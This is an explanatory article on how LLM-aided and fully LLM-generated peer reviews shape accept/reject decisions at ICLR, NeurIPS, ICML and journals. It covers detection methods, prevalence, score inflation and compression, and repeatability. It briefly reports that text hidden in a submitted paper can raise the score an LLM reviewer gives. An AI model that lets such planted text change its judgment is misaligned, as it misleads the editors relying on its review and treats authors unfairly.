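# How LLM reviewers affect editors' and area chairs' decisions in academic peer review

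## How do reviews become a decision, and where does an LLM enter?

In peer review, a few specialists read a paper submitted to a journal or conference and write reports, and an editor weighs the reports and accepts or rejects the paper. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many reviewers have used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind it, to help them read papers and write reports. A few venues now commission reviews from LLMs themselves. Any effect these reviews have on publication comes through the handling editor at a journal or the area chair at a conference, a senior researcher who reads a paper's reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection.

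Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where conferences review full papers and carry about as much prestige as journals. Nearly all the data come from three of them: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Researchers use ICLR most because it keeps the reviews of rejected papers public. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) gathered over 125,000 paper-review pairs from all three conferences for *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, but the NeurIPS and ICML papers were mostly accepted ones.

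### One paper's path through ICLR

ICLR receives papers in late September. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to read, and an algorithm matches them to papers by bids, expertise and conflicts of interest. Under ICLR's 2026 rules, the algorithm assigns three reviewers to each paper and the area chair has to add a fourth by hand, though some papers still end up with three.

Reviewers then have about three weeks to summarize the paper, describe its strong and weak points, write questions for the authors and give it a score. The scale runs from 1 to 10, but *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) lists only six permitted scores for the years it covers, up to 2024. A 1 means strong reject, 3 means reject, 5 means just below the acceptance threshold, 6 means just above it, 8 means accept, and 10 means the conference should highlight the paper. No score is neutral,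 so even an undecided reviewer has to lean towards acceptance or rejection.

Each reviewer also rates their confidence in their own review from 1 to 5. Someone who dislikes a paper but couldn't follow its main proof might score it 3 with a confidence of 2, and a sensible area chair would then rely more on the other reviews.

Each paper gets so few scores that a single one can shift the average considerably. A paper with a 5, a 5 and a 6 averages 5.3, on the reject side of the line. If the third reviewer had given an 8, the average would be 6. Many papers are near that line. In the 2024 and 2025 ICLR data, the mean score was 5.12, with a standard deviation of 1.74, for cases where Sharma and colleagues found no substantial LLM text in either the paper or the review.

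The authors see the reviews in mid-November and have about three weeks to answer them and revise the paper. Reviewers can change their scores during this time, but Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which 75–81% of reviews stayed the same. The area chair therefore usually has the same scores in December that reviewers gave in October.

Next the area chair and the reviewers discuss the papers. They spend most of this effort on borderline papers, whose average scores are close to the level at which ICLR accepts papers. According to ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* for 2025, the organisers identify these mainly by the scores and how far apart they are, and a typical area chair has three or four. That year the area chair had to hold an online meeting with each borderline paper's reviewers, and could give less weight to a reviewer who refused to attend. In 2026 ICLR only encouraged the meetings.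 Scores therefore largely determine which papers get the most discussion, as well as informing the recommendation.

The area chair then writes a metareview, which summarizes the reviews and the discussion and ends with a recommendation to accept or reject the paper. ICLR asks for at least 60 words. A senior area chair, who oversees about 15 area chairs, reads their metareviews and tries to hold them all to the same standard. In January, the senior area chairs and the program chairs, who run the conference, settle the borderline papers and any case where an area chair went against the reviewers.

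On paper, this leaves the area chair quite a lot of freedom. The NeurIPS organisers tell area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* that their judgment "largely determines our program", and ICLR has no rule that turns an average score into a decision. But an area chair who goes along with the scores has less explaining to do than one who overrides them. ICLR tells senior area chairs to discourage metareviews that override the reviewers without discussion, and it puts every such override on the January agenda. If a score is wrong, someone has to notice and then spend time arguing against it.

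Space is the other constraint. ICLR (2026) reports that it accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. Authors had withdrawn thousands of papers before decisions were made, so the rate was 39% among the 13,763 that reached a decision. Individual area chairs have no quota to fill, and ICLR keeps the distribution of scores private and tells them not to grade on a curve. Still, in figures that Russo Latona and colleagues compiled for 2018 to 2024, the overall acceptance rate stayed between 24.3% and 36.0% while submissions grew sevenfold. If the conference stays near that range, a borderline paper accepted because of a generous score probably displaces another.

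ICLR 2026 departed from this routine. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR reset all scores to what they were before the authors' responses, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to guess how the discussion would have ended. The organisers say that acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. Even so, the 2026 scores are not directly comparable with older ones, which reviewers could revise after reading the authors' responses.

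### How consistent the process is without LLMs

Peer review decisions depend a good deal on chance even without LLMs. NeurIPS has twice measured how much by sending the same papers to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept about a quarter of the papers. In 2021, the test covered about 10% of submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23% of those papers.

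A 23% disagreement rate understates how much acceptance depends on the committee, because most submissions are rejects on which it is easy to agree. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100. The 23 disagreements split about evenly, so the second committee rejects 11 or 12 of the 25 papers that the first accepted. That is close to half, and the organisers also concluded that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. Two committees that each picked 25 papers at random would disagree on 37.5%, so human reviewers do better than chance, but by a modest margin.

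Russo Latona and colleagues raise the possibility that this randomness makes any noise LLMs add irrelevant. That is a fair point about errors that are as likely to help a paper as to hurt it, which would be hard to spot in a system this variable. But a consistent bias doesn't cancel out. If reviews written with an LLM tend to be more generous, papers that happen to get one have an advantage, and over thousands of papers that advantage adds up, however noisy each decision is.

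### How journals differ

At a journal, an editor decides, usually without a committee or a shared deadline, and can send the paper back for revision and another round of review. Reviewers often give no scores. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compares reports from ICLR with those from *Nature Communications*, a large general science journal, and finds that the journal uses free-form reports without numerical scores. The 31 journal papers in the sample had 3.1 reviewers each on average, so the editor gets about as much advice as an area chair at ICLR but has no average score to start from.

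An LLM would therefore have to influence a journal editor through its arguments, its tone, or any verdict the report states in words. Findings about inflated scores at ICLR don't apply directly. They are also hard to replicate at a journal like this one, which keeps rejected papers private, so Fichtl and colleagues could study only accepted papers.

### Four ways in

An LLM can enter at several places along this path, and people often use the phrase "AI review" for all of them.

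The most common case is the **LLM-aided review**. A human reviewer submits it under the normal procedure, and a detector finds substantial LLM text in it. The reviewer may have used the LLM to fix some grammar or to write the whole review. For 2026, ICLR allowed LLMs as a general writing aid, required reviewers to disclose any use on the review form, and held them responsible for the content. ICML ran two policies in 2026, which Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. The conservative policy banned LLMs outright, while the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper's quality, list its weaknesses or draft the review.

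A **fully LLM-generated review** is one whose text and score both come from a model. Researchers usually produce these for experiments, because generating the reviews themselves is the only way to be certain that no human judgment went in. Fichtl and colleagues had three models review 50 ICLR papers, filling in the review form one field at a time. Area chairs never see these experimental reviews, but they do see some submitted reviews that closely resemble them. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects examples from the 2026 cycle. One reviewer pasted in a model's answer without removing its introductory remarks. Another complained of too much empty space in a paper, most likely because the model had failed to read the figures.

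An **official AI review** comes from the venue, which labels it as machine-written. The AI conference AAAI gave one to every main-track submission in 2026. Fichtl and colleagues surveyed 111 conferences and journals and found only one other venue with an active AI review programme, the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. The label lets the area chair decide how far to trust the review, whereas area chairs often don't know when a review is LLM-aided. In 2025, ICLR tried a milder use of AI, a tool that suggested how reviewers could make their reports clearer and more specific but didn't review the papers itself.

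The last case is the **LLM-aided metareview**, which the area chair prepares with a model. Russo Latona and colleagues worry about it because a paper has three or four reviews but only one metareview, so there are no others to offset a bad one. A metareview is also shorter and less structured than a review, which makes LLM text in it harder to detect.

### How researchers detect LLM text

Researchers can't watch reviewers at work, so they infer LLM use from the finished reviews in two main ways.

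One way to measure LLM use in reviews is to run a commercial classifier and correct for its mistakes. Russo Latona and colleagues used GPTZero and counted a review as LLM-aided if the tool's estimated probability that a human wrote it was below 0.5. To measure the false positive rate, they ran GPTZero on ICLR reviews written before ChatGPT existed, so any flag had to be an error, and it flagged 1.7% of them.

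The correction is simple algebra. Let *p* be the true share of LLM-aided reviews, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *e* its false-alarm rate. The share it flags is then

*f* = *p·s* + (1 − *p*)·*e*, which gives *p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

*s* is unknown because reviewers don't report which reviews they wrote with an LLM, so Russo Latona and colleagues used *f* − *e* as their estimate. They call it a lower bound because *s* − *e* can't exceed 1, which means the true share is at least *f* − *e*. The bound assumes that the false-alarm rate measured on the old reviews still held in 2024. It would also be invalid if GPTZero had been trained on those reviews as examples of human writing, because the detector would then look more accurate than it is. The company's chief technology officer told them that it had not been.

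The other method works from word frequencies and originates with Weixin Liang and colleagues. LLMs overuse certain words, and "delve" is the notorious one. Researchers take a body of text known to be human and another known to come from LLMs, and count how often each word *w* occurs in both. They then treat a new text as a mixture, in which each word has the probability

*α·P*(*w* | LLM) + (1 − *α*)·*P*(*w* | human),

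and look for the value of *α*, between 0 and 1, that makes the words actually on the page most probable. That value is the estimated share of LLM text. Sharma and colleagues call a review LLM-aided if *α* comes out above 0.15.

This approach is quick and open to inspection, and it can detect partial LLM use. But it ignores word order, and its results depend on the LLM text used for comparison. Sharma and colleagues used the output of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and acknowledge that their method may miss reviews written with Claude or Gemini. Human reviews in the ICLR sample of Fichtl and colleagues averaged 454 words, which is little text for estimating a proportion, so the method is more reliable for a whole conference than for a single review.

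### What a detector can't show

Neither method can establish whether the reviewer or the LLM formed the judgment. If a reviewer spends a day on a paper, decides it deserves a 3, and has an LLM turn rough notes into decent English, detectors may well flag the review. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors frequently classed LLM-polished human reviews as LLM-written. A review will probably pass as human if the reviewer asks an LLM what score to give and writes up the answer in their own words.

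Reviewers who use LLMs give different scores on average from those who don't, but this doesn't by itself show that the LLMs influenced the scores. Reviewers choose whether to use an LLM, and those who do may be busier, less expert in the topic or more lenient to begin with. Any of these could shift the scores without a model having decided anything. Bradley Emi of the detection company Pangram treats the difference as conclusive in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (2025), arguing that if reviewers used LLMs only for wording, their average scores would match everyone else's.

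Asking reviewers is more direct. After ICML 2026, 1,486 reviewers and area chairs answered an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues. Of the reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one use that the policy forbade. The policy forbade handing judgment to the model, from asking it for a list of weaknesses to having it write the whole review. This survey is the closest anyone has come so far to measuring delegated judgment. It relies on volunteers reporting their own rule-breaking, so the true figure could easily be higher.

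### How common LLM use is

Russo Latona and colleagues estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews (4,428 of 28,028) were LLM-aided. Because each paper has several reviews, about half of all submissions received at least one that GPTZero flagged. With a stricter cutoff, which counted only reviews that GPTZero rated less than 5% likely to be human-written, the share of reviews fell to a little over 7%.

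Sharma and colleagues used word frequencies to estimate that 26.65% of reviews contained substantial LLM text at the latest ICLR in their data, which run to 2025. That was nearly double the share from the year before. The same test found substantial LLM text in 3.31% of papers, so reviewers were using LLMs for their writing far more than authors were.

Emi reports that Pangram's detector classed 15,899 ICLR 2026 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Pangram's "fully AI-generated" label describes only the text, and a human submitted each of these reviews and may have chosen the score. Pangram sells detection software and Emi's post urges conferences to adopt it, which is a reason for some caution. But when Emi tested the detector on reviews from 2022, it classed none as fully AI-generated and made only a handful of smaller errors.

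LLM use has almost certainly grown, since each method finds far more of it than in earlier years. But the rise from 15.8% to 26.65% to over half is a poor measure of how fast, because the three figures come from different detectors with different definitions of LLM use. Liang and colleagues' widely cited range of 6.5–16.9%, from several computer science conferences, is the share of review text rather than the share of reviews.

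The most recent figures come from ICML 2026, where Kim and colleagues could compare Pangram's classifications of reviews with reviewers' own reports of LLM use. Under the conservative policy, which banned LLMs, Pangram detected some sign of AI in 47.8% of reviews, but only 22.5% of reviewers reported using an LLM. Some were presumably hiding it, and others may have used a grammar checker with a built-in LLM, which the policy excused. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers reported using an LLM, but Pangram detected signs of AI in only 63% of reviews. Two of the three most commonly reported uses were understanding the paper and going over related work, which may leave no trace in the review's text.

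Outside computer science, there is little evidence beyond surveys. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI during peer review. That is in line with the conference figures, but it doesn't show what the reviewers used AI for.

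## Do LLMs score papers higher than human reviewers do?

LLM use this widespread can affect decisions if it changes the scores that area chairs see. That depends on whether the LLM or a human picks the score. Most models that review papers on their own score them higher than human reviewers do, often by one or two points out of ten, although some recent models score about the same as humans or a little lower. When a human writes the review with an LLM's help, the score is only slightly higher on average, mostly because of higher scores for weak papers.

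### Inflation and compression

Score inflation is the average amount by which a reviewer's or model's scores exceed human scores for the same papers. Score compression means that scores fall within a narrow range, so weak and strong papers receive nearly the same score. A model can have either without the other, as the following example of five invented papers shows.

| Paper | Human reviewers | Model A (inflated) | Model B (compressed) |
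|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Average | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |

Model A scores every paper 1.5 points higher than the human reviewers do. If the conference accepts papers that score 6 or above, it would accept three papers using Model A's scores and two using the human scores. But anyone who knows about the 1.5-point difference can subtract it and recover the human scores exactly.

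Model B doesn't inflate scores, since its average is also 5, but it puts every paper below the line, and only 0.8 points separate the best paper from the worst. It still ranks the papers correctly, so in principle someone could stretch the scores back out. But on a form that takes only whole numbers, all five papers would get a 5, and no one could recover the ranking from the scores.

Real models often do both, so the amount of inflation depends on which papers they review. For example, a model that gives every paper a 6.5 scores 3.5 points above humans on a paper they rate 3, and 1.5 points below them on a paper they rate 8. Its average inflation is large on a weak batch of papers and negative on a very strong one, even though it gives both batches the same scores.

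### GPT-4o's scores

Sharma and colleagues at Cornell University measured both problems in one experiment. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o review 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Of these, 480 were human-written and 60 were LLM-aided, meaning that the word-frequency method found substantial LLM text in the paper itself. The prompt combined an existing reviewing template with the conference's guidelines and didn't ask the model to be lenient or harsh. The researchers avoided the newer GPT-5 because its training data could well have included the original reviews.

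GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. Its scores were higher than the human scores for the same papers by an average of 1.6 points for human-written papers and 2.2 points for LLM-aided ones. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper and used its score as a rough measure of the paper's quality. The other human reviewers' scores rose with that measure, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Since a 6 is above the acceptance threshold, GPT-4o was in effect recommending nearly everything, including papers that human reviewers clearly wanted to reject.

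On a separate sample of accepted ICLR 2025 papers, LLM scores were only about 0.7 points higher than human scores. A small gap is expected if LLM scores cluster in a narrow range, because human scores for accepted papers are already close to the 6 or 7 that GPT-4o usually gives.

### Newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors differ a good deal from it and from each other. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of twelve models from five developers with those of human reviewers on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most models scored the papers higher than humans did. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored them 1.5 to 2.4 points higher, depending on the conference. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the ICLR papers lower than humans did, by 0.45 points for 2023 and 0.54 for 2025, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored below the human average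 at all three conferences.

GPT-5.4 may not be strict with ordinary submissions. ICLR presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few for short talks (spotlights) or long talks (orals). Li and colleagues drew their 2025 sample evenly from orals, spotlights, posters and rejected papers, so about three quarters of it had been accepted, compared with under a third of the ICLR 2025 papers in the Cornell data. Any model whose scores fall in a narrow range will look stricter on a sample that strong. GPT-5.4 may also have seen some of these reviews in training, since they were public and all predate it.

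Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, dealt with both problems. They chose three models whose training data ended before the ICLR 2026 submission period, and reported the results separately for 100 rejected papers, 100 posters and 100 orals on similar topics. They also removed the decisions from the PDFs and switched off web search. On the 2026 scale, the score just below the acceptance threshold is a 4 rather than a 5. The median scores were:

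| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4's and Claude's scores didn't differ significantly from human reviewers' scores on rejected papers or posters, and were lower on orals. Gemini scored all three groups higher than humans did and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. GPT-4o inflated scores most on rejected papers, but two of these three models showed no significant inflation there.

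Score compression hasn't gone away to the same extent. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none separated orals from posters, whereas the human scores clearly did. No model gave a 0 or a 10, though human reviewers sometimes did. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because it sets one LLM review against the average of several human reviews, and a single human reviewer would also separate the groups less clearly. Failing to distinguish orals from posters also does limited harm, since the conference accepts both.

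Other tests of fairly recent models still found heavily inflated scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. Although the prompt told the models to keep "incredibly high standards", their scores averaged 7.3 and 6.1 respectively, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) gave three older or smaller models only the titles and abstracts of 232 ICLR 2025 papers, chosen to cover the full range of human scores. Results varied widely across the studies.

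| Model | Papers | Average gap from human scores | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 480 human-written ICLR 2025 papers | +1.6 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B | ICLR 2025, about three quarters accepted | +1.8 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | ICLR 2025, about three quarters accepted | −0.5 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | 60 random ICLR 2026 papers | +3.0 | Baumann and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 random ICLR 2026 papers | +1.8 | Baumann and colleagues |
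| Llama-3.3-70B | 232 ICLR 2025 abstracts | +3.4 | Huang and Zhou |
| GPT-4o-mini | 232 ICLR 2025 abstracts | +2.1 | Huang and Zhou |
| GPT-oss-120B | 232 ICLR 2025 abstracts | +1.0 | Huang and Zhou |

Llama-3.3-70B appears twice in the table, with gaps of 1.8 and 3.4 points. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 were released four months apart and are 3.5 points apart in the table, though some of that difference surely comes from the different papers and prompts. Changing the prompt alone can move a paper across the acceptance threshold. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the developers of an automated reviewer ran it on three papers they had submitted to an ICLR workshop. With its default prompt, written for a top conference, it scored all three below the threshold. After they adjusted the prompt to the workshop's standards, it scored one above the threshold, the same one the workshop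 had accepted.

The gap between LLM and human scores also varies by research field. On ICLR 2025 papers, Li and colleagues often found larger gaps in areas such as machine learning systems and causal reasoning than in neuroscience or reinforcement learning. They also found that text hidden in a paper can raise the score an LLM gives it.

Area chairs therefore can't easily correct inflated scores by hand. There is no standard amount to subtract, and an area chair who suspects that a score came from an LLM usually doesn't know which model or prompt produced it.

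### How well the scores track decisions

Scores that are too high can still put papers in the right order. A common measure of this is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the share of all possible pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper in which the accepted paper has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If the conference in the invented example accepts papers 4 and 5, all three columns have an AUC of 1, because the AUC doesn't depend on how high the scores are or how closely they bunch. Rounding Model B's scores to whole numbers would make every pair a tie and lower its AUC to 0.5.

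Baumann and colleagues measured how well review scores predicted the final decisions on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human review and at least one that Pangram's detector classed as fully AI-generated. They found that a paper's average human score predicted the decision better (AUC 0.822) than its average AI score did (AUC 0.710).

Area chairs based those decisions partly on the human scores, so an AUC against decisions measures how much influence a score had as well as how accurate it was. If area chairs simply followed the average human score, its AUC would be close to 1 even if the reviewers had picked their numbers at random. Area chairs do follow scores closely. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) reports that the average reviewer score alone gives an AUC of about 0.955 for decisions at ICLR 2019 and 2021.

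Area chairs at ICLR 2026 also saw the AI-generated reviews, so the objection applies to both figures, but more to the human one. Papers had 3.9 reviews on average, and Pangram flagged about a fifth of all reviews, so a typical paper in the comparison probably had one AI-generated review and two or three human ones. Human reviews would then make up most of the average the area chair saw, and their average would be less noisy because it pools more opinions. Both effects would favour the human scores even if one AI-generated review were as good as one human review.

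Judging reviews one at a time avoids the pooling problem, and Sharma and colleagues did this for LLM-aided reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025. They counted a review as matching the decision if it gave an accepted paper more than 5 or a rejected paper 5 or less. Human reviews matched 77.7% of the time and LLM-aided reviews 73.8%. That gap is fairly small, but among papers that the set-aside human reviewer had scored 5, 91.6% of the LLM-aided mismatches gave more than 5 to a paper that ICLR rejected.

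Researchers have also tested models on papers whose area chairs never saw the models' reviews. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, AI assessments alone predicted ICLR decisions with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.81, depending on the model and the statistical method, while human assessments of ten aspects of each paper reached 0.86 to 0.88. Combining the two worked better. For ICLR 2021, GPT-5-mini's assessments plus two of the human aspects reached 0.904, compared with 0.872 for all ten human aspects alone. This suggests the model's assessments added information that the human ones lacked, although its training data may have included some of the 2021 decisions, which were already public.

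The best result for LLM reviewers comes from developers testing their own system. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that its automated reviewer was 66.0% accurate on papers from after its model's knowledge cutoff, compared with 66.3% for humans. The human figure comes from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers, and it measures how well one committee's decisions predict the other's. This benchmark is fairer than the AUCs above because neither committee took part in the decision it was predicting, but it is also low because the committees often disagreed. On papers from before the cutoff, which the model may have memorized in part, the automated reviewer was 69.1% accurate, but its difference from the human figure was well within chance.

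A model can rank papers fairly well and still be useless for deciding which to accept if its scores are too high or too low. Huang and Zhou measured ranking and decisions separately, counting a score of 6 or more as an accept. Judged against the human scores, GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 0.682. But it gave 97% of papers a score between 6 and 8, and it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. Its decisions matched the human ones for 42.2% of papers, while rejecting every paper would have matched 60.3%.

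To fix this, they raised the model's cutoff until it rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did. They tested this on all 11,513 scored submissions to ICLR 2025, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.112, still far below the 0.341 for one human reviewer compared with the average of the others.

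Moving the cutoff corrects for inflated scores, but it can't separate papers that the model scored the same. In the 232-paper sample, 87 papers tied for GPT-4o-mini's highest score, and no cutoff can identify the best of them. GPT-4o-mini is a small model and read only the abstracts, so newer models that read whole papers may well do better. Someone would still need to check what range their scores fall in before using them.

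### Reviews that people write with an LLM

Area chairs never saw most of the scores described so far. The reviews they see that involve LLMs are mostly LLM-aided, and a person may have chosen the score. Comparing the average score of all LLM-aided reviews with that of all human reviews can mislead, because the two groups may cover different papers. A better method is to take only papers that received both kinds of review and subtract each paper's average human score from its average LLM-aided score. Differences in paper quality and topic then don't affect the result.

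At ICLR 2024, Russo Latona and colleagues found that LLM-aided reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher than human reviews did (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19). Using 10,945 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025, Sharma and colleagues found a difference of 0.24 points for human-written papers, which made up nearly all of the sample. The two studies used different detectors and partly different years, which could explain why their estimates differ. Both estimates are probably a little low, because detectors misclassify some reviews and so make the two groups look more alike than they are.

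A quarter of a point is a small difference. The average would rise by that much if one in eight LLM-aided reviews gave a 5 where a human review would have given a 3.

The increase is concentrated in weaker papers. Sharma and colleagues again set aside one human review of each paper and sorted the papers by its score. Where that score was 3 or less, LLM-aided reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews. The difference was close to zero for medium and strong papers. In a regression that compared reviews within the same research areas, it was very slightly negative for accepted papers (−0.05 for those written by humans).

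Sorting the papers by a separate review matters because one harsh reviewer can make a paper look weak. If the researchers had sorted by the same human scores they were comparing with the LLM-aided ones, some papers would have landed in the weakest group only because they drew a harsh reviewer. Almost any second reviewer would have scored those papers higher, with or without an LLM.

LLM-aided reviews therefore show the same pattern as GPT-4o's own reviews, but more mildly. Their scores are slightly higher than those in human reviews, mainly for weak papers, and slightly closer together. For human-written papers, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.55 in LLM-aided reviews and 1.74 in human ones. GPT-4o alone scored such papers 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did, more than six times the 0.24-point difference for LLM-aided reviews.

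The difference may arise because reviewers lower the model's suggested score, ask it to be more critical, or choose their own score and use the model only for writing. Averages can't show which of these happened. The average gap would also be 0.24 if 15% of the reviewers had copied a score as inflated as GPT-4o's and everyone else had scored as usual. An area chair would want to know which reviews had copied scores, because those scores would give almost no information about the paper.

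Both teams treat the within-paper difference as an effect of using an LLM. Their method doesn't establish this, because it controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers, and those who use LLMs may be more lenient to begin with. The pattern on weak papers resembles GPT-4o's, so the models plausibly had some influence, but reviewers too rushed to find a weak paper's flaws could also produce it.

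Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict all this in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, where they write that LLM use doesn't significantly affect reviewers' scores. They studied 9,775 LLM-aided reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and 5,884 from NeurIPS 2023 and 2024. They used software to label each sentence by the aspect of the paper it discussed, such as originality, soundness or clarity, then checked whether reviews that mentioned an aspect more often also gave higher scores. The correlations were tiny, between −0.05 and 0.06.

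All the correlations are within LLM-aided reviews, and the study never compares those reviews' scores with human scores for the same papers, so it doesn't test whether LLM-aided scores are higher. If every LLM-aided score were a full point higher, the correlations would be the same, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the scores. The result therefore isn't evidence against the within-paper comparisons, which were designed to detect that kind of shift. Wu and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish causes, and they describe their results as broadly in line with the higher scores that Russo Latona's team found.

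### Do LLM-aided reviews favour LLM-aided papers?

If LLMs give higher scores to text that resembles their own output, authors who write with an LLM could benefit when a reviewer uses one too. The raw ICLR scores for 2024 and 2025 seem to show this pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-aided reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and LLM-aided papers 0.63 points higher. After they adjusted for research area, the gap was 0.376 points larger for LLM-aided papers than for human-written ones, a difference much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

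Most of the apparent extra leniency of LLM-aided reviews toward LLM-aided papers disappears when reviews of the same paper are compared. LLM-aided reviews scored 0.34 points higher than human reviews on LLM-aided papers and 0.24 points higher on human-written papers. The difference of 0.096 is borderline evidence at best (p = 0.058). When the researchers split the papers into four groups by quality, no group showed a significant difference, and in one group the sign was reversed.

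This happens because LLM-aided papers tend to be weaker, and LLM-aided reviews give weak papers higher scores whether or not an LLM helped write them. In the quality comparison, 52% of the LLM-aided papers were in the lowest-quality group, against 27.5% of the human-written ones. If LLM-aided reviews added 0.45 points to every paper in that group and nothing to any other, LLM-aided papers would gain 0.11 points more on average than human-written ones. That is about the size of the 0.096 gap, so the gap can be explained without favouritism towards LLM-aided papers.

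GPT-4o's scores fit the same account. It probably scored LLM-aided papers lower than human-written ones, as human reviewers did, but by a smaller margin. Human reviews in the wider ICLR data averaged about 5.1 for human-written papers and 4.2 for LLM-aided ones. GPT-4o's excess over human scores was 0.6 points larger for the LLM-aided papers. Adding its excess for each kind to these averages gives roughly 6.7 for human-written papers and 6.4 for LLM-aided ones, so the larger excess need not mean that GPT-4o favoured LLM-aided papers. Among accepted papers, where human scores for the two kinds are about equal, the difference in excess vanished at ICLR and was negligible in the NeurIPS and ICML samples.

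Some doubt remains about papers of middling quality. A regression comparing different papers within the same quality group found significant extra leniency towards LLM-aided papers, of about half a point. The within-paper method found nothing clear there, and it is more trustworthy because it holds the paper fixed. But it covered only 131 LLM-aided papers in the two middle groups, so it could easily have missed a modest preference.

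General leniency in LLM-aided reviews could still help weak LLM-aided papers as a group if those papers received such reviews more often than other papers did. That could happen under ICML's 2026 rules, which matched authors and reviewers by whether they chose the conservative or the permissive policy on LLMs. Sharma and colleagues warn that such matching could lead the conference to accept more weak LLM-aided papers. Their concern assumes that authors who write with LLMs also tend to choose the permissive policy. This seems likely, but their data end before ICML tried the matching.

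## Why can a stable score be mistaken for a confident one?

An area chair who isn't sure about an LLM's score can run the paper through the model again. If five runs give 6, 6, 7, 6 and 6, the score looks firm, but the area chair has learned only that a sixth run would probably give a 6 too. Repeatability is how closely a model's scores agree when it reviews the same paper again. Whether the paper deserves a 6 is a question of validity, which is how well the score tracks the paper's quality. The confidence rating on the review form is separate from both, and it may have little to do with how often the reviewer is right.

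Validity also depends on how the area chair uses the score. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), which compares LLM and human scores on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions, points out that an average close to the human one, close scores on individual papers and a similar ranking of papers support different claims. An area chair who only sorts papers by score needs the order to be right, but one who counts a 6 as a vote for acceptance also needs the level to be right. Running the model again doesn't test whether the order or the level is right.

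### What averaging removes

A simple model of a single score makes the difference easier to see:

*s* = *a* + *λq* + *m* + *e*

Here *q* is the paper's quality. The constant *a* sets inflation, and raising it lifts every score. The constant *λ* sets compression, and when it is close to 0, a much better paper gets only a slightly higher score. The last two terms are errors. The LLM makes the error *m* every time it reads this paper, perhaps because it always misses the same gap in a proof. The error *e* changes from run to run, because an LLM normally picks its words partly at random, and a harsh sentence early in a review can lead to a lower score at the end.

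If *m* and *e* are independent, the average of *K* runs has an error variance of

Var(*m*) + Var(*e*)/*K*.

More runs shrink the second part and leave the first alone. They don't change *a* or *λ* either.

In an invented example, *λ* is 1, *a* is 0, and the standard deviations of *m* and *e* are 1.0 and 0.3 points. An area chair who runs the model five times sees only the spread among the five scores, and would estimate the error of their average at 0.3/√5, or 0.13 points. The actual random error is √(1.0² + 0.3²/5), or about 1.01 points, more than seven times as large. With a hundred runs, the estimate would fall to 0.03 points, but the actual error would still be 1.00.

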